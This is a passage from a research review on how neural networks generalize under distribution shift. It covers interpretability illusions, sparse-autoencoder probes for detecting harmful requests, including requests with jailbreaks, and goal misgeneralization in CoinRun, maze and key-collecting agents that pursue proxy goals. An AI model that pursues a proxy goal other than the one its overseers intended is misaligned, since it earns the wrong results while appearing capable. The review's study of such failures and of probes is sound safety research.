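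In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) go much further than Huang and colleagues, claiming that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. Most fitted networks fail this criterion, and even a highly accurate one can, so it is little help in deciding which of a model's answers to trust.

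### Explanations that fit only familiar data

Causal abstraction replaces a network with a simpler description and checks the description on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a description still matches the network when the inputs shift. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks then had to predict the type of a closing bracket whose opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier. They were perfect on familiar bracket structures, nearly perfect on new structures and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

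Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer using common interpretability methods. One method kept only the few directions in which the layer's internal vectors vary most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures, but it often failed on new structures where the original succeeded. Anyone relying on it would have predicted failures that didn't happen.

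Another simplification would instead have made the network look more robust than it was. It made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, and it matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

The main directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. That is often enough to find the matching bracket in familiar strings, but new strings require finer distinctions. Friedman and colleagues chose the directions using training strings, and they suggest that including OOD strings would reduce the problem. This might not eliminate the problem, because a feature that matters for generalization can account for very little of the variation in the activations.

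The same thing happened in larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions of these networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. In one case, simplifying a single attention head left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket. Even these larger networks were small, and each test simplified only one component.

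### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a more ambitious way to simplify activations, because nobody has to name the variables first. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_W d_W

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction and each z, called a latent, is the strength of the corresponding direction. Training penalizes the error in reconstructing x and the number of nonzero latents. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept. One of the SAEs in the next study had about 131,000 latents, with roughly 114 active at a time.

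If latents did correspond to concepts, they should help under distribution shift, because a probe restricted to a few relevant latents would have less opportunity to learn spurious features than one trained on the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, they selected the latents that differed most between the two answers and trained a simple classifier on them. Under normal conditions, these SAE probes beat the best ordinary probe on only 2.2% of the tasks.

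For eight of the tasks they also built shifted test sets, for example by translating the sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression on the full activations generalized better overall. The clearest failure was on the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence. One latent, which an automatic method had labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The label was accurate for the data used to produce it, but someone relying on it would have wrongly predicted that the latent would work in French.

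Kantamneni and colleagues had another language model rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to AI safety, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. Their shifted test set had requests from different sources and different jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe had a perfect AUC on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes on about 20 SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar data and noticeably worse after the shift. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

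One of their measurements helps explain this. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, so any loss had to come from information the SAE had discarded. The loss was 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on the shifted set. As with Friedman and colleagues' four directions, the discarded information hardly mattered until the data changed.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best latents responded to question marks, and only the harmless requests contained questions. They corrected this before training the probes, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and machine-written text, where the machine-written text ended in a period more often. They could also find this flaw with an ordinary probe.

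Both studies test whether a probe can recognize a property of the text, not whether it can predict what the model will do. They are still relevant because a forecast made from latents would depend on those latents keeping their meaning. Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research lower priority for the time being, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and unexplained failures.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) disputes the conclusion that linear probes solve the problem. It tests linear probes and SAEs on new combinations of known concepts, such as A with C after training on A with B and B with C, and finds that both fail. The difficulty arises when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Suppose three concepts have the two-dimensional activations (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first lies halfway between the other two, so no straight line can separate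 it from both.

The paper recommends sparse coding, which runs a separate search for each activation to find the smallest set of concepts that explains it, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates the set in one step. In the example, (1, 0) could be the first concept or the sum of half of each of the others, and the search would return the first because that explanation uses only one concept. On a problem like harmful intent, however, sparse coding could hardly improve on a linear probe that already scored 0.999 under shift.

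## The CoinRun agent that learned to reach the end of the level

Most of the networks discussed so far give one answer to each input. An agent chooses a long series of actions, and if it learns the wrong lesson from its rewards, it may use its other skills to pursue something its designers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

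The agent trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level. The agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

### Wrong goals, lost skills and wrong rewards

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in a new environment, but it earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible.

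In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it crossed the terrain skillfully but followed the partner from one penalty to the next, which is goal misgeneralization. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the penalties.

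In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent scores poorly on it in the new environment. This differs from the problem of a wrong reward, where the agent can behave badly and still score highly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together.

To separate wrong goals from lost skills formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

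p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum covers possible goals R, and the second covers fixed rules d that map each observation to an action without pursuing a goal. The weights η are the prior probabilities of each goal and rule. If the reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device, the behavior counts as goal misgeneralization. The researchers tested this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

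| Constructed path | −log p_agent | −log p_device |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes to the goal's old location | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 |

The calculation correctly classifies the second path as goal-directed and the third as not. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that sensible prior probabilities for the goals are hard to choose.

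Shah, Varma and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would get it to do the task. Both definitions describe behavior and don't require the agent to represent a goal internally, so whether a goal can be found inside the network is a separate question.

### How often the agent gets the coin

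An agent that runs to the end of the level will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before. However, Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

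When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the moved coin much more often in testing, and a larger share helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last 20% of every training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

Variety helped less in a second game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed therefore depends on which two goals training has to separate.

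The proxy goal does not have to match the intended one perfectly in training. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxy goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does.

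Other researchers had suggested looking for this kind of failure in the maze and the key game before Langosco and colleagues built them. Those suggestions came from thinking about the training environment and didn't require examining a network.

### Running right or running to the wall

An agent that has learned to reach the end of the level might be heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right.

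The agent's network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward. Training uses this estimate to improve the actor, the part that chooses actions. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But the estimate peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or return to it.

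### What attribution found in a CoinRun network

Before these experiments, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a network trained on CoinRun that failed only about one level in 200. They measured how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the critic's estimate, using a method similar to the one DeGrave and colleagues applied to X-rays. They grouped these contributions into a few directions and looked at the game images that activated each direction most strongly. Some directions responded to buzzsaws, some to enemies, one to coins and one to long walls.

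The researchers checked these labels by editing the weights so that the next layer could no longer receive one of the directions. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and barely affected other failures. Removing the direction for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. These were predictions from internal features, but they were about an edited network on ordinary levels. They were also incomplete, because the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them.

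Hilton and colleagues did not move the coin, but they noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and used this to explain why some contributions had an unexpected sign. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same result on every training level, but if the coin were in the middle of a level with no wall nearby, the first would add 1 point and the second would add 3.

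Their analysis would have been a poor basis for predicting Langosco and colleagues' result. In one case the critic misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98%. This suggests that coins affected that critic's estimates, whereas they had no discernible effect on the later critic's. Both findings may be correct, because the networks differed in architecture and training length, and the versions of the game differed slightly. Even an accurate account of the critic would not have been enough to predict what the actor would do.

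### Editing the cheese in a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Mini and colleagues chose this agent because it was already known to misgeneralize, so they were explaining a failure rather than predicting one.

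They did make one forecast, using features of the maze rather than the network. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, which is the accuracy of always guessing "cheese". A regression on three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path. Fitting the regression required thousands of observed choices in shifted mazes, so the forecast was calibrated on the agent's behavior in those mazes.

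To find where the network represents the cheese, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through it. The layer has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations that roughly maps onto the maze. They looked through the channels and picked out 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They tested these 11 by activation patching, which meant replacing the channels' activations with those from a second maze and checking whether the most likely action changed at the square where the two paths diverge. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices mainly through the location of the cheese.

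The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the average probability per step of moving directly toward the target. In small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must track cheese in other ways too. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

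Another edit subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the same difference did not make it more likely to. In a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference attracted the agent to the corner and subtracting it did nothing. Someone who had found the cheese channels before deployment would have known that cheese influenced the agent, but not how often the agent would go to the corner instead. That depends on how the network weighs the two, and Mini and colleagues did not find the part of the network that does this.

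### Whether there is a goal to find before the test

There is a general argument that no inspection could have predicted the CoinRun result. If the coin and the end of the level coincide on every training level, every policy that reaches one also reaches the other, so the reward does not train the network to represent them as separate goals. It may have learned only to respond to a mixture of cues, such as the coin, the wall and open ground to the right. When a new level separates the cues, the outcome depends on which of them is strong there. On this view, the agent does not have one goal rather than the other until it encounters the new situation, so there would have been no such goal for an earlier inspection to find.

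Some of the evidence fits this view. The same maze agent goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in short episodes where monsters were almost always present, so it also learned to collect shields. In longer episodes it destroyed the monsters but still collected too many shields, though it collected apples too. Its goal was somewhere between the intended one and the simplest proxy. Shah, Varma and colleagues define an agent's goal relative to a setting, so an agent may not have a single goal across all settings.

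But part of the argument is clearly wrong. Training fixes the weights, and the weights determine how likely the agent is to take each action on any new level, even one nobody has tried. In Hilton and colleagues' example, a network that adds 1 point for the coin already differs from one that adds 3, before anyone moves the coin. It is still unclear whether the weights contain something simple enough to read and general enough to forecast from.

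The network that Hilton and colleagues examined had separate directions for coins and long walls, although every level ended with both. This doesn't show that the agent had separate goals for them, but it gives some reason to doubt that training would merge the two goals. Trained agents also resolve the ambiguity between goals in consistent ways. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with different random seeds learned the same proxy goals. In another maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so its choice depended more on color than on shape.

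Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal training will produce. But they expect that the biases of the network and the training method usually make one goal much more likely than the others. If they are right, it may be possible to predict the goal from the training history alone. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this approach on simple agents.

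*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines internally represented goals to include both explicit reward models inside a network and learned representations that play a similar role. This definition makes it more plausible that CoinRun agents have goals, but it also makes those goals harder to locate, because a goal need not be a distinct variable.

An experiment could help decide between the two views. Researchers would train many agents on levels that never separate the two goals, examine each agent only on those levels, and record a prediction of its behavior on several kinds of new level before testing it there. If the internal measures predicted the agents' choices better than the training recipe did, that would mean the agents had a goal that could be identified from their internals. If the choices instead depended on incidental details of the new levels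 that none of the measures could predict, the indeterminacy argument would be much more plausible.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues' bracket networks are the closest existing case, since their attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule they would follow on new ones. But those networks were classifiers, and different random seeds produced different rules. The CoinRun agents all ran right, so there was no difference between them for an internal measure to predict. The maze agent is not a clean test either, because the cheese moved within its corner region during training. Langosco and colleagues also trained a network with the cheese always in the corner square itself, and looking for cheese channels in that network would be more informative.

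### Training on the levels that separate the goals

Designers may be able to prevent the failure without predicting it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training environments that include a few "distinguishing levels", where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so an agent that does badly on a few rare levels loses very little reward.

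Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within a tolerance of 0.02 of the best possible. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop with such an agent. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.8 on each of them, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.72. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent can exist whenever the share of distinguishing training levels is no larger than the tolerance. The proof does not imply that training will produce one, and in CoinRun, ordinary training corrected most of the problem with only 2% of levels changed.

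An alternative is to minimize regret, the difference between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary will keep choosing such mazes until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

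The guarantee follows in a few steps:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret everywhere.
2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
3. If training gets within 0.02 of that minimum, the agent's average regret is at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels.
4. This includes the mixture it meets in deployment, so the shortfall of 0.72 can't occur.

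Nobody has to know the proxy goal in advance, but the adversary must be able to produce levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, and the reward must be correct on those levels. If every available level has the coin at the end, regret can't distinguish the two goals. The guarantee also assumes near-perfect training. In the grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly sampled levels led to goal misgeneralization. The regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too.

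### Decoding goals from a language model

Agents built on language models usually receive their goal in a prompt, so researchers can compare the stated goal with what the model does and with what its activations encode. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons for GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model saw a text map of a grid with walls and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

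The model made more suboptimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the researchers added a key and a locked door that blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they added the key without a door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time.

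This result resembles the Keys and Chests result, but it is weaker evidence of a wrong goal. Without a door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. When there were two routes, it succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without, a difference that may be due to chance in about 100 pairs of runs. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin has failed at its task, but this model usually took a small detour at most.

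Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the activations held more information about the layout and later steps, while afterward they held mostly information about the next move. A decoded map could help explain a bad move, because the model may be heading correctly toward the goal's position on an inaccurate map. Behavior alone can't distinguish that from not pursuing the goal.

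The map is less useful for forecasting which goal the model will pursue. The prompt already gives the goal's position, so a probe that finds it may only be recovering information stated in the prompt. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study of how language models represent future states. The researchers had planned to probe for the final state of the path the model did not choose. Before measuring any activations, they found that in all 300 pilot worlds this state matched the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded without the model representing any path. They replaced the target, but a simple program given the map's connections could still compute the new one.

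A harder test would use runs in which the model pursues a goal other than the stated one, as when GPT-OSS-20B went for the useless key. If a probe on the activations before the first move could identify those runs, it would be detecting information that is not in the prompt.

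## Maze agents whose preferences were predicted from their training history

An agent's training history may be enough to predict its goal, even if nobody can find that goal in its network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young tested this on 298 agents that learned to find colored shapes in mazes. After training, they presented each agent with pairs of objects and tried to predict which one it would choose, based on the list of objects it had learned to reach.

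Each maze is a newly generated 8-by-8 grid, which the agent sees as an image. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. In each stage of training, the goal has one fixed color (black, red or blue) and one fixed shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring), so there are 12 possible goals.

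Twelve agents learned one goal each. Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent further on every red or black goal, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. Training for the other 190 agents also included distractors, objects that earned no reward.

Agents trained without distractors had never seen two objects in one maze, so their reward did not determine what they should do in a maze with two. For the test, Brown and Young added the color green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent in 100 mazes per pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

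### Choices that fit a ranking

The agents could have behaved erratically on these pairs. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, and B scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

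Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted the object the agent chose more often for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This is some evidence against the view that an agent's behavior on new levels depends mostly on incidental details, since its choices on some pairs helped predict its choices on others. But the scores come from the same agent's choices in the same kind of test, so this is not yet a forecast from training history.

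### What the first goal leaves behind

Brown and Young measured how much each color or shape affected an agent's preferences by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. After one stage of training, shape usually had a stronger effect than color. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. Although an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

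After a second stage of training, agents still valued features that had appeared only in the first goal. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. Brown and Young confirmed this across the two-stage agents by comparing them with agents whose first goal had a different feature in place of the one being tested.

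An old goal can also inhibit the learning of a new one. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained first to find a red object of another shape and then to find a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

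A likely reason is that the agent could already reach the new goal by looking for red. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but sometimes it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent was already pursuing. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early keeps a network from learning others.

The order of the goals matters when they share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less when they appeared in the second goal than in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

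### Simulating training with ten numbers

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. In ordinary policy gradient training, each update changes a network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The maze agents have 4.8 million weights. Latent policy gradients make the same kind of update to just ten numbers, which stand for what the agent values:

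1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten 0s and 1s, one for each color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross.
2. Describe the agent by a list w of ten numbers, all with the same starting value. The value of an object to the agent is v = φ · Sw. The saliency matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how much it affects the others.
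3. Simulate the first stage of training. The probability of reaching the goal is P = e^v / (1 + e^v). Change w in small steps to increase P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and τ sets its weight.
4. If there is a second stage, simulate it in the same way, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
5. Predict the agent's choice between objects a and b. The probabilities of reaching a, b or neither are in the proportions e^(v_a), e^(v_b) and 1.

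The entropy term keeps the goal's value from growing forever. Without a distractor, the gradient in step 3 is

(1 − τv) × P(1 − P) × Sᵀφ

The first factor is zero when v = 1/τ, so training stops when the goal reaches that value. The last factor is the only one with a direction, so w can move only along Sᵀφ. These two facts are enough to calculate where a full stage of training ends:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

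The numerator is how much the goal's value still has to rise, and the formula adds just enough Sᵀφ to w to make up the difference. Geometrically, this projects w onto the nearest list that gives the goal a value of 1/τ.

### A red cross, then a red diamond

Suppose S is the identity matrix, so that the agent learns every feature at the same rate and training on one feature doesn't affect the others. Let all the values start at 0 and let the target 1/τ be 4.

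| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross in total | Red diamond in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on a red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The first stage has to raise the value of the red cross from 0 to 4, and it splits the increase equally between red and cross, so each is worth 2. The red diamond therefore starts the second stage already worth 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more, so red rises to 3 and diamond to 1, while cross stays at 2.

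The old shape still has a higher value than the new one. By step 5, this agent should choose a red cross over a red diamond about 73% to 27%, even though its most recent training was on the diamond. Reversing the two stages would give red a value of 3, diamond 2 and cross 1. If the goals had no feature in common, as with a red cross and a black diamond, all four features would end at 2 whichever goal came first.

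This resembles a result from animal learning called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young based their method partly on a theory of conditioning that explains blocking this way.

Persistence and inhibition also resemble the effect described in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which overfitting to its first experiences damages an agent's later learning. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have more recently preferred measurable explanations, such as neurons that have stopped responding. The example above doesn't require any loss of learning ability, because the agent can learn as well in the second stage as in the first but has less to learn.

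### The fitted saliency matrix

Brown and Young fit S, τ and the starting value to the choices of many trained agents. They fit 57 numbers in total, and every agent shares the same values. They simulate each agent's training, compare the predicted choices with the observed ones, and adjust the numbers to reduce the difference.

S is hard to interpret, but SSᵀ measures how similar two features are in their effect on training. Its diagonal entries give each feature's strength. Cross is the strongest at 8.9, followed by ring and plus at 6.1, blue at 4.8, red at 4.5, diamond at 3.5 and black at 1.6.

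These numbers explain the difference between the two agents trained on red objects. When values start at zero, the formula assigns about 67% of a red cross's value to its shape and 33% to its color. For a red diamond, it assigns 44% to shape and 56% to color.

The other entries describe what Brown and Young call feature confusion. Diamond and circle have a similarity of 1.3, so training on diamonds raises the predicted value of circles, which were never a training goal. Cross and ring have a similarity of −1.5, so training on one lowers the value of the other.

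Distractors change the calculation because the agent has to learn to avoid them. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond, S is again the identity matrix, and all values start at 0, so the agent is equally likely to reach the goal, the distractor or neither. The first update raises the value of cross by 2 units, lowers diamond by 1 and raises red by only 1, because red also attracts the agent to the distractor. The distractor makes these mazes distinguishing inputs, since an agent that values only red no longer reliably gets the reward.

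### Comparisons with simpler models

Brown and Young compared the full method with four variants and with a baseline that gives all three outcomes equal probability. The table shows the prediction error as KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The first column is for training histories held out of the fit. For the other two, they fitted the method to simpler histories and tested it on more complicated ones.

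| Method | Held-out histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, no confusion between features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
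| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Predictions based on only the last stage are clearly worse, so the first goal is needed to predict the agent's behavior. But ignoring the order of the stages increases the error on held-out histories by only 0.002. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their method may not capture it fully. The mix of histories probably contributes to the small effect, since only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature, which is when order matters in the example above.

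The second column is a better test of whether order matters. The full method, the version that ignores order and the version that uses only the last stage should all make the same predictions for an agent with one stage of training, so any difference between them on two-stage agents comes from how they combine the stages. The full method has a clearer advantage here, at 0.185 against 0.202, even though it was not fitted to any agent with a second goal.

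Any such method that adds up the values of an object's features can only be so accurate. Brown and Young estimated this limit by fitting feature values directly to each agent's choices, which gave an error of 0.125. On the same data, the full method had an error of 0.151, so it achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. Giving every object a separate value for each agent reduced the error to 0.092, which suggests that the agents' preferences were not purely additive.

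The full method also predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, and was right for 87.71% of the pairs without a near-tie. The figure falls to 79.03% when Brown and Young count only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects, probably because this adds many pairs that the agent mostly ignored. Both figures come from agents used to fit the method, but its error was almost the same on held-out histories, so overfitting is unlikely to have raised either figure much.

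### A forecast that does not look inside the network

Latent policy gradients predict an agent's preferences from its training history and from parameters fitted to how other agents behaved on the same kind of test. The ten numbers in w summarize predicted behavior, and Brown and Young did not look for them in any agent's activations or weights. Their results show that goal generalization can have a predictable structure, but not that researchers could find this structure by inspecting the network.

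Researchers might be able to find channels in Brown and Young's agents that respond to red objects or to crosses, like the cheese channels that Mini and colleagues found in another maze agent. They could then test whether the channels' influence on the agent's actions grows and shrinks with the simulated values. If it does, they could try to read the values from an agent whose training history they don't know.

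### What the training history leaves out

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so they couldn't measure how much agents with the same history differ. They argue that having many similar histories serves much the same purpose as repeated runs. This is reasonable for average effects such as persistence, but it doesn't show how far a particular agent might depart from its forecast. Some of the method's remaining error may come from random variation between training runs, which can't be predicted from the history.

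Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then found that it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze. Of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most also strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The agents mostly remained good at navigating, so they differed in what they pursued rather than in skill.

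How images encode color seems to explain this. Yellow consists of a red channel and a green channel, and an agent can find a yellow line using either one. Which channel it learns to use depends on the seed. On a black background, about half the agents preferred a red line and the rest preferred a green one. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

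Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A forecast based on their training history would be the same for all 512, so at best it could estimate how common such agents are.

The same experiment also shows that the forecaster has to know the relevant features in advance. Someone who described the training goal as "yellow" and "line" would have left out the feature that many of the agents were using. Brown and Young built their objects from a short list of colors and shapes, so they knew what to include. They acknowledge that adding up feature values may not work for goals that don't divide so neatly into features. They also tested only one network architecture and one training algorithm, on a single kind of task with at most two stages. Shape may outweigh color only in that architecture, and Langosco and colleagues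 found the reverse with their yellow gem.

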